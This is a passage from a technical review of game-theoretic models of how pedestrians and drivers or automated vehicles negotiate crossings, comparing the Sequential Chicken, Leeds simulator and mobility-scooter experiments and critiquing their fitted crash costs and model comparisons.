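The second and third headset experiments also aimed to find car settings that pedestrians would like. After each interaction, the experimenter asked whether the car had seemed more natural and realistic than the time before, then changed its settings. The experimenter could choose from eight grid sizes, ranging from 3 to 40 cells, and turn lengths of 0.02, 0.5 and 1 second. The experimenter normally moved one step at a time but could use intuition to make other changes.

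The average preferred settings were 16 cells and 0.34 seconds in the second experiment, and 19 cells and 0.35 seconds in the third. Camara and colleagues took the similarity to mean that people want the same driving style in both experiments. But the eight grid sizes on offer average 18.5 cells, so random choices would have produced much the same result. The turn lengths are also weak evidence. The earlier write-up gives the second experiment's average as 0.344 seconds. With one preferred setting for each of the nine people, that average is possible only if five chose the shortest turn, two the middle one and two the longest. A car set to the average would therefore use a turn length that none of them preferred.

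Camara and colleagues also report that participants sometimes rejected settings they had approved several times before, and sometimes could not tell two different settings apart. These responses may be reasonable, because the car chooses its speed partly at random and, even with fixed settings, can brake on one approach and hold its speed on the next. Some participants found the car unnatural when it slowed down and then kept driving, which a player in Sequential Chicken often has to do.

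The adjustments also make the fitted costs harder to interpret, because the pedestrians in these two experiments faced a car that could behave differently each time while the experimenter was asking them to judge it. Camara and colleagues say that inferring people's own costs and the car behavior they prefer from the same interactions confounds the two. They planned to replace the automated car with a person driving a virtual one.

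### How far the fitted costs can be trusted

Camara and colleagues present the board, floor and walking studies as demonstrations of a method, and the studies succeed in showing that a laser scanner and software can turn two people's movements into moves in a game, and that a computer can search for the costs that best explain those moves. The method would be useful for large sets of street recordings.

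The samples are too small and the participants too alike for the numerical results to apply to the general public. The participants in the floor, walking and headset studies were staff and students at one university. Men filled 22 of the 26 places in the headset experiments, nobody was over 39, and some people took part in two or three. Camara and colleagues expect the headset results to vary between countries but to hold on British roads, because they asked participants to act as they would in real life. However, the studies included no children or older people, who may judge gaps differently.

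Each fit also gives one crash cost for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether a minority of players were bold or all of them played mixed strategies. Most participants played several games, so the data could begin to separate these two cases, but individual estimates would be very rough with five games each.

A deeper problem arises when the players have unequal costs, as a pedestrian and a car do. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of going depends on the other player's costs. A pedestrian who slows early would therefore be responding to the car's costs, and the fitted crash cost would reflect the pedestrian's beliefs about those costs. The method avoids this problem only by assuming equal costs.

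The method also has trouble measuring a large crash cost from behaviour near the crossing, because the size of that cost hardly affects how the players should move there. An experiment would need to observe people much farther out, where a high crash cost makes a difference, but real pedestrians may not yet be paying attention to the car at that distance.

Soni and Fox gave their own vehicle a crash penalty of 100 seconds. They cited the walking and virtual reality studies as the basis, though none of the values fitted in those studies converts to 100 seconds.

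## Linked driving and walking simulators

Participants in Camara and colleagues' headset studies faced a programmed car. Researchers at the University of Leeds had a human driver and a human pedestrian interact by linking a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. They used the recordings to compare several game models with each other and with a simpler statistical model, and concluded that drivers and pedestrians do not play a Nash equilibrium.

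### One street, two simulators

In *Who goes first?* (2023), Kalantari, Yang and colleagues seated the driver in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome on a moving platform. The pedestrian walked in a separate room, nine metres by four, with the same street projected onto its floor and walls. Each saw the other's movements in real time, but the driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres.

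The two people in each of the 32 pairs never met. The experimenters asked both to imagine they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe, and reminded them that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings. They told drivers to keep to 30 miles per hour, about 13 metres per second. A bus stop hid the approaching car from the pedestrian until a tone, which the driver could not hear, signalled the pedestrian to step to the kerb. The tone sounded when the car was three to seven seconds from the crossing, and the step took about a second, so the car was two to six seconds away when the pedestrian had to decide whether to cross. The time gaps below are counted from that moment.

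Half the crossings were zebra crossings and half were unmarked. Each pair completed 40 trials, four for each of the ten combinations of crossing type and time gap. The equipment failed to record one of the 1,280 trials. The rest contained no collisions, and in fewer than 1% of them the driver had to brake hard or swerve.

### Who went first

The pedestrian crossed first in 836 trials, or 65%. At zebras, every pedestrian went first whenever the car was at least four seconds away. At unmarked crossings, just over 80% of pedestrians went first even when the car was six seconds away. Kalantari and colleagues fitted a regression to all the trials, and its coefficients imply that removing the zebra had the same effect as bringing the car about 2.7 seconds closer.

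Pairs differed a great deal. Nine of the 32 pedestrians went first at the zebra in every trial, however close the car was. Three never went first at an unmarked crossing, while three others did so even when the car was only two seconds away. After the regression accounted for the conditions, differences between pairs made up 43% of the remaining variation. Personality questionnaires explained little of it. The difference between the pedestrian's and the driver's concern for other people's welfare had no significant effect on who went first, and a taste for intense experiences had a small effect in an unexpected direction.

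Because each pair met 40 times, the trials also help to show whether some pedestrians are bold and others timid, or whether everybody randomises. The large differences between pairs suggest that boldness accounts for much of the variation. But the repeated meetings also let a driver learn what to expect from a particular pedestrian, which a driver in the street usually can't do.

Pedestrians took longer to start crossing at zebras than at unmarked crossings, although they had priority at zebras. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that pedestrians and drivers had more to negotiate there. In their account, a hurried driver slows a little, sees the pedestrian hesitate and carries on, which makes the pedestrian more doubtful, until the driver stops.

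### The logit model and the first payoff table

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, fitted five models to these trials. The simplest is a logit model, a standard tool for predicting which gaps in traffic pedestrians will accept. It adds up a score,

*U* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*W*,

where *T* is the car's time to arrival and *W* is how long the pedestrian has been waiting. It then turns the score into a probability of crossing first, 1/(1 + e^−*U*). The constant *b*₀ has one value for zebras and another for unmarked crossings. The driver's choice does not appear anywhere in the model.

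The other four models are games. They combine two payoff tables with two ways of solving them. The first table comes from a 2019 model by Wu and colleagues, with the car's payoff first in each cell:

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −*k* − *acT*, −*k* − *acS* | *k* + *aT*, *k* − *aS* |
| **Car waits** | *k* − *aT*, *k* + *aS* | *k* − *aT*, *k* − *aS* |

The risk term *k* is 1/*T*, so it grows as the car gets closer. It lowers both players' payoffs if both go and raises them otherwise. *S* is the time the pedestrian needs to cross the lane, and *a* is the weight on time gained or lost. The multiplier *c*, which is at least 1, accounts for the extra delay when both go and someone has to brake suddenly. The weight *a* falls as the pedestrian's waiting time grows, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had assumed. Pedestrians in the simulator crossed first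 less often after a long wait, but the "waiting time" included the whole pause since the previous trial, so it is a poor measure of impatience at the kerb.

This is a game of Chicken in which the loss from a crash, if both go, is of the same order as that from an ordinary delay. The payoff table also has no term for the type of crossing, so it gives the same prediction at a zebra crossing as at an unmarked crossing with the same time gap.

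### The second payoff table

Kalantari and colleagues wrote a second table to correct this and other assumptions that they doubted. At a zebra it reads:

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −*nk* − *acT*, −*k* − *acS* | −*nk* + *aT*, −*a*(*T* + *S*) |
| **Car waits** | −*a*(*T* + *S*), *k* + *aT* | −*amT*, −*amS* |

The multiplier *n*, also at least 1, raises the risk penalty for a road user who goes without priority. At a zebra crossing this is the driver, who loses *nk* by going even if the pedestrian waits. At an unmarked crossing the researchers gave the driver priority, so the pedestrian loses *nk* by going and the driver gains *k* by passing a pedestrian who waits. A road user who lets the other go first loses the car's arrival time plus the pedestrian's crossing time. The multiplier *m* sets the loss when both wait.

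Each table has two pure equilibria, "car first" and "pedestrian first", at ordinary settings. Kalantari and colleagues set these aside and solved both tables for the mixed equilibrium. For the first table, the pedestrian goes with probability

2*aT* / (2*k* + (1 + *c*)*aT*).

### The dual accumulator

The second way of solving the tables is a model of how people might deliberate, which Golman, Bhatia and Kane published in 2020. It is called a dual accumulator because it tracks two minds at once. Each player builds up a preference for each of their own actions while guessing what the other is coming to prefer. In the Leeds version, the value *V* of action *i* at step *t* of the deliberation is

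*V*(*i*, *t*) = (1 − *ω*) *V*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *ω* Σⱼ *Q*(*j*, *t* − 1) *u*(*i*, *j*).

Here *u*(*i*, *j*) is the payoff from action *i* if the other side chooses *j*, and *Q*(*j*, *t* − 1) is the probability that the other side currently gives to *j*. The sum is therefore the average payoff of action *i* against the other's present leanings. The update rate *ω* sets how much of the old value this new average replaces. The player's own probabilities follow from the values:

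*P*(*i*, *t*) = exp(*λV*(*i*, *t*)) / Σₕ exp(*λV*(*h*, *t*)).

A player with a high *λ* nearly always picks the action with the higher value, while one with a low *λ* chooses almost at random. Both players update together until no probability changes by more than 0.001 in a step. In Golman and colleagues' original version, each player drew one of the other's actions at random at every step, instead of averaging, and added its payoff to a running total.

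### One trial solved both ways

Suppose the car is four seconds from a zebra and the pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross the lane. Let *a* be 0.25, *c* be 2, and *m* and *n* both be 1.2, which all lie within the ranges that the researchers allowed. The second table then becomes:

| Zebra, car four seconds away | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −2.30, −2.00 | 0.70, −1.88 |
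| **Car waits** | −1.88, 1.25 | −1.20, −1.05 |

In the accumulator, both players start undecided, at 50%. Against an undecided opponent, going is better than waiting by 0.74 for the driver and 1.09 for the pedestrian, so both start to lean towards going, the pedestrian faster. With *λ* at 3 and *ω* at 0.1, the driver's inclination to go reaches 63% after five steps and the pedestrian's 75%. By the ninth step the pedestrian's has passed 82%, above which the driver does better by waiting. The driver's inclination to go then falls, which encourages the pedestrian further. They settle with the pedestrian going 99% of the time and the driver 22%.

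At an unmarked crossing the driver has the early advantage, and the same process runs the other way:

| Chance of going, car four seconds away | Zebra | Unmarked crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, mixed equilibrium | 82% | 87% |
| Car, mixed equilibrium | 95% | 91% |
| Pedestrian, accumulator | 99% | 40% |
| Car, accumulator | 22% | 98% |

The mixed equilibrium wrongly predicts that a zebra crossing makes the pedestrian slightly less likely to go and the driver slightly more likely. The reason is that each side's probability of going has to keep the *other* side indifferent. The zebra makes going less attractive to the driver, so the pedestrian must go less often to restore the driver's indifference. Other parameter settings do not correct the error, because the published formulas imply that whenever the pedestrian's probability of going at the zebra is valid, the probability at the unmarked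 crossing is at least as high.

### How well the models fitted

The researchers fitted the payoff values separately for each pair. The full results are in Kalantari's doctoral thesis, *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (2023). The root mean squared error is the typical gap between the predicted and observed share of trials in which the pedestrian went first, so 0.1 means ten percentage points. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) score overall fit with a penalty for each fitted number, and the penalty is heavier in BIC. Lower is better in every column except the first, which counts the fitted numbers.

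| Model | Fitted numbers | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second table, accumulator | 162 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 706 | 1,541 |
| Logit | 128 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 885 | 1,544 |
| Wu table, accumulator | 99 | 0.209 | 0.290 | 1,157 | 1,667 |
| Wu table, mixed equilibrium | 96 | 0.262 | 0.339 | 1,284 | 1,778 |
| Second table, mixed equilibrium | 160 | 0.237 | 0.568 | 1,985 | 2,810 |

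Kalantari and colleagues report that the best accumulator model cut the error by 70% at zebras and 67% at unmarked crossings, compared with the Wu table under the mixed equilibrium. The reductions calculated from the errors in the thesis are somewhat smaller, at 66% and 59%. Either way the improvement is large, but the baseline could not distinguish a zebra from an unmarked crossing, a difference that mattered as much to pedestrians as 2.7 seconds of time gap.

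The logit model came second and is a fairer baseline because it accounts for the type of crossing. The best accumulator model's error was 41% lower than the logit model's at zebra crossings and 29% lower at unmarked crossings. But the accumulator used 34 more fitted parameters, and the two models have nearly equal BIC scores.

The second table fitted the trials worst of all under the mixed equilibrium. This model, with 160 fitted parameters, did slightly worse than always guessing that the pedestrian had a 65% chance of going first.

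Kalantari and colleagues also compared the number of steps the accumulator takes to settle with how long pedestrians took to start crossing. Over 823 crossings, the rank correlation was 0.213, which is statistically significant but weak, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in rank. Most pedestrians set off within one to two seconds, and the model distinguished poorly between these cases. Its steps do not correspond to events on the road. The car's time to arrival stays fixed while the players deliberate, so the model, unlike Sequential Chicken, covers a single decision.

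### Whether the pairs departed from Nash equilibrium

The rest of the article's title, "Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium", is broader than the study's test. Kalantari and colleagues tested only the mixed equilibrium of a game played once, with two particular payoff tables, and compared it with a rule that could end up anywhere.

The pure equilibria might have done much better. At zebra crossings with gaps of four seconds or more, every pedestrian went first, as in the "pedestrian first" equilibrium. A model in which priority selects the equilibrium would predict all of those trials correctly without any fitting. It would do badly at unmarked crossings with long gaps, where it predicts that the driver goes first but most pedestrians crossed anyway. The payoffs are probably at fault. With a six-second gap and a lane that takes 3.5 seconds to cross, the pedestrian can be clear well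 before the car arrives, even if the driver never brakes. There is no conflict, yet both payoff tables still penalize the players for going at once.

A pure equilibrium would also need an error term, such as the occasional coin toss in Camara and colleagues' fits. The accumulator has one, *λ*, but the Nash models had none. Part of the accumulator's advantage may therefore come from including this term rather than from its account of how people think.

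The accumulator also reaches an equilibrium once its probabilities stop changing. Each action's value then equals its average payoff against the other side's probabilities, which defines a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. As *λ* increases, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium of the same payoff table. In the worked example, the accumulator settled near "pedestrian first" at the zebra and near "car first" at the unmarked crossing, so it acted as a noisy rule for choosing between the two pure equilibria.

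Kalantari and colleagues doubt that any other payoff table would let the mixed equilibrium match the other models, because it sets each player's probabilities from the opposing player's payoffs alone. The backwards zebra effect supports them on this point. A planner that assumes pedestrians play the mixed equilibrium would wrongly expect them to hold back more where drivers have most reason to give way. Sequential Chicken as published avoids this problem only by assuming that both players have the same costs. The result is much weaker evidence on whether drivers and pedestrians settle on an arrangement where one goes, the other waits, and neither would want to change. At the zebras, they mostly seem to have done so.

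Another weakness is that the researchers judged the models on the same trials they used to fit them. Each pair contributed 40 yes-or-no outcomes, which the winning model fitted with five payoff values per pair and two accumulator values shared by all pairs. The information criteria penalise this flexibility but can't replace a test on new data. The researchers had also used the experiment to help design the second table, and they adjusted the allowed parameter ranges by hand until each model fitted as well as it could. The ranges were tighter for the mixed equilibrium, partly to keep its probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, its *c* could not exceed 2, while the accumulator's could reach 5.

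### Real zebra crossings in the same city

Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, checked the simulator against two zebra crossings in Leeds, each recorded by camera sensors for a week in May 2022. One was an ordinary zebra across a two-lane road. The other was staggered, with a refuge in the middle, like the virtual one. The researchers watched the video clips and removed buses, larger groups and people who were not trying to cross, which left 562 encounters between one car and one pedestrian or couple.

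The comparison mainly tested relative validity, meaning that the same factors push behaviour in the same direction in both settings. Absolute validity would require the numbers to match. The share of pedestrians going first rose with the time gap in both settings, and the two curves correlated at 0.94 for the staggered crossing and 0.90 for the ordinary one. Each correlation rests on only five time gaps, and any two curves that rise together will correlate highly.

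The numbers from the simulator and the street matched less well. Drivers who gave way lost about 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 2.6 in the street. The researchers suggest that the instruction to hurry made drivers and pedestrians more assertive, or that people brake differently in a simulator. Simulator pedestrians walked more slowly, perhaps because they felt less at risk. When the encounter began, most drivers in the street were travelling at up to 12 metres per second, while most in the simulator were travelling at 12 to 15. Both street sites were zebra crossings, so the comparison doesn't cover unmarked crossings, where priority is least clear and a game model would be most useful.

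The researchers also refitted the five models to the street data, this time with one set of values for everybody. Kalantari gives these AIC scores, where lower is again better:

| Model | Ordinary zebra | Staggered zebra | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second table, accumulator | 116 | 274 | 367 |
| Wu table, accumulator | 112 | 272 | 371 |
| Wu table, mixed equilibrium | 130 | 247 | 375 |
| Logit | 120 | 243 | 377 |
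| Second table, mixed equilibrium | 160 | 289 | 459 |

The large gaps between the models had mostly disappeared. Across both crossings, the Wu table under the mixed equilibrium, which had lost heavily as the baseline in the simulator study, came within nine points of the best accumulator and slightly ahead of the logit model. It clearly beat both accumulators at the staggered crossing. Kalantari and colleagues point out that using a single set of values for everybody hides the differences between people, which the accumulator had captured well. The Wu table also does not distinguish zebra crossings from other crossings, but this no longer mattered because every crossing was a zebra. The second table remained the worst under the mixed equilibrium, so getting the effect of the zebra backwards is not its only problem.

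Kalantari's thesis tested the models only once on data not used to fit them, using the values fitted to each of the 32 simulator pairs to predict the 562 street meetings. None of the five models predicted them well, though the best accumulator and the Wu table under the mixed equilibrium were slightly less inaccurate than the others. Kalantari attributes the poor predictions to the treatment of waiting time, which mattered in the simulator but hardly arose in the street, and to using the same values for each pair at both zebras and unmarked crossings. The general form of the models carried over to real traffic once the researchers refitted them, but a planner using the simulator's values would have misjudged pedestrians on streets a few miles from the laboratory.

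## Crossings in front of a real automated vehicle

Soni and Fox put 27 people in front of a physical vehicle that chose its own speed by playing Sequential Chicken, whereas the Leeds pedestrians faced a projected car with a human driver. *OpenPodcar* (2022) describes an earlier version of the vehicle and the plan for the experiment. Soni (2024) gave a first account of the experiment in *Game theoretic interactions between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, and Soni and Fox published the results in April 2026.

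### A mobility scooter that plays Chicken

The vehicle is a converted mobility scooter with a hard canopy and room for one passenger. *OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) gives its full design so that other laboratories can build it, for about $7,000 from new parts or $2,000 with a used scooter. It can reach 15 kilometres per hour, but Soni and Fox capped it at about a twentieth of that, 0.2 metres per second, for the experiment. The vehicle uses a single camera, which records distance as well as colour, to track the pedestrian and to help work out its own position.

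Ordinary open-source navigation software plans the vehicle's path. The game only decides how fast the vehicle follows it, in these steps:

1. The controller assumes that the pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line and finds where that line crosses the vehicle's planned path.
2. It calculates when each would reach that point at full speed. If the times differ by enough for one to pass completely before the other arrives, there is no conflict and the vehicle drives on.
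3. Otherwise, it divides both paths into boxes, 0.2 metres long for the pedestrian and 0.08 metres for the vehicle, and counts how many boxes each has left.
4. It looks up that state in the solved game and draws FAST or SLOW with the equilibrium probabilities. FAST leaves the vehicle's speed alone and SLOW halves it, for the next half second.

The controller then starts again from the pedestrian's new position and heading. It can handle only one pedestrian at a time.

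The navigation software would normally steer around a person in the way, or stop and reverse. Soni and Fox prevented this by deleting pedestrians from the camera images before the images reached the planner. The game controller was therefore the only software reacting to people, and it had no stop action. As a safeguard, a passenger held a switch that cut power to the motor when released. A brake that engages whenever the motor has no current then held the vehicle.

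The box sizes do not quite match the half-second decisions. Soni and Fox chose them so that each side would cover about two boxes per second at full speed. The model's FAST move is two boxes per turn, so a turn lasts one second, but the vehicle drew a new move every half second. If it drew FAST and then SLOW within one turn, its movement fell between the two moves the model allows.

### Twenty crossings each

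Each participant had to complete 20 crossings, starting six to eight metres from the collision point, while the vehicle started 4.3 metres from it. The printed instructions said the vehicle would change its speed "like a human driver", either to let the person pass or to try to get in front. Participants had to put one foot in every half-metre tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 metres per second, in proportion to the vehicle's low speed.

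Soni and Fox fixed the number of crossings rather than the length of the session, so that participants who wanted to leave early had a reason to hurry. Each crossing took one to two minutes. If the passenger had to stop the vehicle for safety, the participant counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed. The instructions did not say whether a failed crossing had to be repeated. Repeating it would have taken a minute or two, but without that requirement a "collision" carried almost no penalty.

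After each crossing, the passenger moved the vehicle's starting point closer to the collision point if the pedestrian had won and farther away if the pedestrian had lost. Psychologists use a similar procedure, called a staircase, to find the stimulus that a person notices half the time. The adjustments kept the contests close, which produced more conflicts to study.

### What people did

The vehicle touched nobody in the 540 crossings and made three emergency stops, all of which participants provoked on purpose. Soni and Fox found a conflict in 572 of the 5,773 data points they recorded, or about one conflict point per crossing. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of the conflict points and the vehicle won 43%.

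These shares are a poor guide to who had the advantage, because the staircase pushes both towards 50%. The vehicle would soon have a large head start against a bold pedestrian who kept winning, and would start far back against a timid one. The staircase also hides differences between people. The win rate varied by only about eight percentage points between participants, whereas some of the Leeds pedestrians always went first at a given type of crossing and others never did. The head start that the vehicle needed to win half the time against each person would be a better measure of boldness, but the paper doesn't report it.

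Pedestrians chose SLOW at 150 of the 572 points, or 26%. Soni and Fox plotted this share against the pedestrian's distance from the collision point and searched for the crash cost that best fit the model to it. With a crash cost of 3 seconds, the model fit the data well from four metres down to one metre. The probability that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from about 0 at four metres to nearly 1 at the end, following the S-shaped curve the model predicts.

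The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, since any pedestrian who grows more cautious as a vehicle approaches would produce a similar one. Soni and Fox compared the model only with versions of itself that used other crash costs, from 2 seconds to a million. In the Leeds simulator, a plain logit model with no game theory outperformed every model based on a Nash equilibrium. A logit curve for yielding against distance is the obvious alternative to test here, and anyone can do so because Soni and Fox have released their data.

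The measurements are also coarse. In tests of the vehicle, Soni and colleagues found that the camera placed pedestrians within 0.2 metres of their true position. Between two decisions, a participant covers 0.2 metres at 0.4 metres per second (FAST) and 0.1 metres at half that speed (SLOW), so the difference is smaller than the possible error in position. A constant error would not matter, but one that varied between decisions would make steady walkers appear to yield. Camara and colleagues' earlier fits allowed for some random moves, but this one assumed that everybody played optimally.

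### Two players with different games

The vehicle played as though a collision were as bad as losing 100 seconds, and the best fit for the pedestrians was 3 seconds. Soni and Fox acknowledge the difference and say that it was unavoidable, because they had to program the vehicle before they could measure anybody. But in the equilibrium they fitted, both sides have the same crash cost and both know it. The two strategies look very different when solved on the published grid with half-second turns:

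| Distance to collision point (pedestrian) | Boxes left | Chance of SLOW, crash cost 3 s | Chance of SLOW, crash cost 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | 16 | under 1% | 20% |
| 2.4 m | 12 | 1% | 51% |
| 2.0 m | 10 | 5% | 57% |
| 1.6 m | 8 | 19% | 60% |
| 1.2 m | 6 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.8 m | 4 | 57% | 66% |

A vehicle following the right-hand column will usually yield before a pedestrian following the 3-second column starts to consider yielding. If both start at 16 boxes, the pedestrian wins about 95% of the time.

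A pedestrian who knew how the vehicle played could do even better by never yielding. From a tie at 16 boxes, the vehicle would fail to yield in about one meeting in 200. If a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, that risk would be equivalent to an average delay of less than a fiftieth of a second, while yielding always loses at least one turn. Yet people did yield, so the 3-second figure would make their behaviour sensible against a vehicle that used the same figure, but not against this one.

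Participants may not have known that the vehicle was so cautious. If they learned this over their 20 crossings, they should have yielded less towards the end of the session. The released data could show whether yielding declined, although the moving start line would make the trend harder to interpret.

Many of the conflicts were probably not ties either. The controller counts a conflict whenever one side could not pass completely before the other arrived. If the scooter is about 1.5 metres long, it needs more than seven seconds to move its own length at 0.2 metres per second, so it would still be in conflict if it were due to arrive several seconds before the pedestrian. Soni and Fox fitted every conflict as though both sides thought they would arrive together. The fit therefore treats a pedestrian who slows down because the scooter is plainly ahead as if they were yielding in an even contest.

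### The last metre

Within a metre of the collision point, the model predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but nearly all participants yielded. Soni and Fox suggest that people may freeze in surprise when a vehicle gets uncomfortably close. They also point to the model's lack of a stopping action. At least one participant walked off the prescribed line to get around the vehicle, which the model doesn't allow.

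The discrepancy matters a great deal in the model, because a pedestrian who is certain to stop at the end, like a car with an unconditional safety rule, gives the other side no reason to slow down earlier. The equilibrium that Soni and Fox fitted at four metres depends on the pedestrian being equally likely to stop or walk on at half a metre. They consider the discrepancy unimportant in practice because pedestrians seldom get that far without yielding.

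The discrepancy is good for road safety. People seem to avoid most of the risk the model predicts at close range by stopping at the last moment, at least when the vehicle is this slow.

### What a crash cost of 3 seconds means

Soni and Fox were surprised by the low figure and offer several explanations. A collision at these speeds would hardly hurt, and participants knew that somebody would step in to prevent one. The fitted penalty may also include the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. Soni and Fox favour discomfort in the abstract and confidence in the safety passenger in the conclusion, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. They propose that later models have a small penalty for closeness and a much larger one for contact.

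The speed limit alone probably explains much of this. The vehicle needed five seconds to travel one metre. Under Camara and Fox's formulas, with their usual reaction times and strip width, a pedestrian who can start walking at an ordinary pace depends on such a vehicle's cooperation only when it is between about 0.2 and 0.6 metres away. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, that range spans 14 metres.

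The table compares the figure with those that Camara and colleagues fitted in their laboratory and headset studies:

| Setting | Other player | Length of a turn | Crash cost in turns of delay | Crash cost in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Person | None fixed | About 0 | About 0 |
| Floor game | Person | 2 s | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Walking freely | Person | 0.09 s | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Headset, 2019 analysis | Virtual car | 0.02 s | 7.5 | 0.15 |
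| Headset, 2021 analysis | Virtual car | 0.02 s | No ratio | No figure |
| Real vehicle | Mobility scooter | 0.5 s | 6 | 3 |

Soni and Fox describe their study as the first real-world validation of the headset results. The crash costs are close when measured in turns, at 6 for the real vehicle and 7.5 in the 2019 headset analysis, but in seconds the real vehicle's crash cost is 20 times higher. If a turn with the real vehicle lasted one second, as the box sizes imply, its crash cost would be only 3 turns.

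Neither unit reflects the time participants lost by yielding, because someone who waited for the whole scooter to pass lost several seconds, not one turn. If yielding delayed them by about seven seconds instead of half a second, the same behaviour would suggest that they treated a crash as equivalent to losing about 40 seconds. That is still tiny for real traffic, and it would be unwise to use any of these figures in a car's planner.

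The experiment also had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded, and none facing one that held its speed. Soni and Fox's vehicle did make progress, but without those groups it is impossible to say how much time the game saved or how much of people's yielding was a response to it. Some participants may have waited out of politeness, or because the instructions told them to decide when they wanted to let the vehicle pass.

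### Other robots and games of Chicken

Few other experiments put a person and a physical robot on a collision course and analyse the result as Chicken. *Should Robots Chicken?* (Torre, Linard and colleagues, 2021) examines how a robot's human likeness and apparent autonomy affect the paths people take in such a game. A related paper, *Formalizing Trajectories in Human-Robot Encounters via Probabilistic STL Inference* (Linard, Torre and colleagues, 2021), uses paths collected in an online study to examine whether, when and how a person walking straight towards a robot will turn aside. These participants could swerve, which Soni and Fox's participants were not supposed to do, but no physical robot could bump into them.

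In a study that Robohub describes, 40 people played Chicken with iCub, a humanoid robot. According to *Robot Eyes Gaze & Brain Behavior* (2021), the players sat opposite iCub and watched two simulated cars rush towards each other on a screen. The game paused just before impact, and the robot either met the player's gaze or looked away. Its gaze affected how people played, but Sequential Chicken does not include such a signal.

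In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues come closer to a street encounter. They gave Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, a dominant and a submissive way of behaving. Each participant met both versions, walking towards the robot head-on and across its path, while the researchers recorded how people moved and how safe they felt. The study does not test an equilibrium, but unlike Soni and Fox's experiment, it has the same people face both an assertive robot and a yielding one.

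## Recorded traffic

Street cameras and drones film people on real journeys, who could be badly hurt if they misjudged a gap. The footage records what they did, but not how much they minded waiting or what they expected of each other, so researchers have to infer both from movement. In their 2020 review, Camara and colleagues wrote that enough data to study interactions between pedestrians rigorously had only recently become available. Several teams have since fitted games to recorded traffic, mostly to test whether road users play a Nash equilibrium or something looser.

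### Turning film into a game

Researchers first find the conflicts, using software that tracks every road user, projects each path forward and looks for pairs who would reach the same place at about the same time. Pascucci, Rinke and colleagues (2017), in *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles*, automated this for a shared street in Hamburg, whose design leaves pedestrians and drivers to negotiate the space. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, applied a stricter test to vehicles in six collections of recorded traffic. They kept a crossing or merging pair only if the two reached the shared space within a second of each other and at least one changed speed by much more than it usually did with nobody in the way.

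Researchers then choose the actions available to each road user. *Smart Interaction* (Zhang and Fricker, 2022) lets the pedestrian cross or wait and the driver yield or not. *An Interaction Game for Prediction of Road Users' Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Ezzati Amini, 2022) also lets people swerve left or right. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers drivers turning left across oncoming traffic that has the right of way. The turning driver picks one of three accelerations (−1, 0 or 1 metre per second squared) and the oncoming driver one of five (from −2 to 2), which makes a table of 15 cells. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020), a driver first picks a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then an exact path and speed.

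Each cell of the table needs a payoff, usually a weighted sum of things the camera can measure. Sarkar and Czarnecki use the driver's progress, the smallest gap to another vehicle and whether the driver respects a pedestrian's right of way, with weights set by hand. Most other teams estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, as in the laboratory studies.

Estimating the weights of a game is circular because a pedestrian's payoff from crossing depends on how likely the driver is to yield, which depends on the driver's own weights. Zhang and Fricker start by guessing the probabilities that the pedestrian crosses and that the driver yields. They find the best weights for that guess, use them to recalculate the probabilities, and repeat until the values stop changing. This is a form of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, and it usually converges within 150 rounds.

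Inverse reinforcement learning uses whole recorded trajectories to search for rewards under which the recorded behaviour would be close to the best available. Mah'd Alsaleh applied it to three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York in the thesis *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions*. The thesis models each encounter as a Markov game, in which both road users choose again at every moment as their positions change.

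### Players who make mistakes

A pure Nash equilibrium gives zero probability to any choice outside it, so a single driver who hesitates would contradict it. Behavioural game theory offers models of people who make mistakes or think only a few steps ahead.

The dual accumulator from the Leeds study settles into a quantal response equilibrium, the error-prone version of Nash that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined in 1995. In its usual logit form, the car goes with probability

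*P*(go) = exp(*λU*(go)) / [exp(*λU*(go)) + exp(*λU*(yield))].

*U* is the average payoff of an action, given the pedestrian's probabilities. As in the accumulator, a higher precision *λ* means fewer mistakes. The pedestrian has a matching formula. The two sides are in equilibrium when both formulas hold at once, so that each responds to how the other actually behaves, including any mistakes.

Level-k models drop the equilibrium requirement. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0, a level-2 player to level-1, and so on. A cognitive hierarchy model is similar, except that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels in the proportions that actually occur.

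The table applies these models to the single crossing game with a delay of 3 seconds and a crash cost of 300. Payoffs are in seconds, and level-0 players choose each action with equal probability. The cognitive hierarchy assumes that steps of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5.

| Model | Car goes | Pedestrian goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, mixed | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
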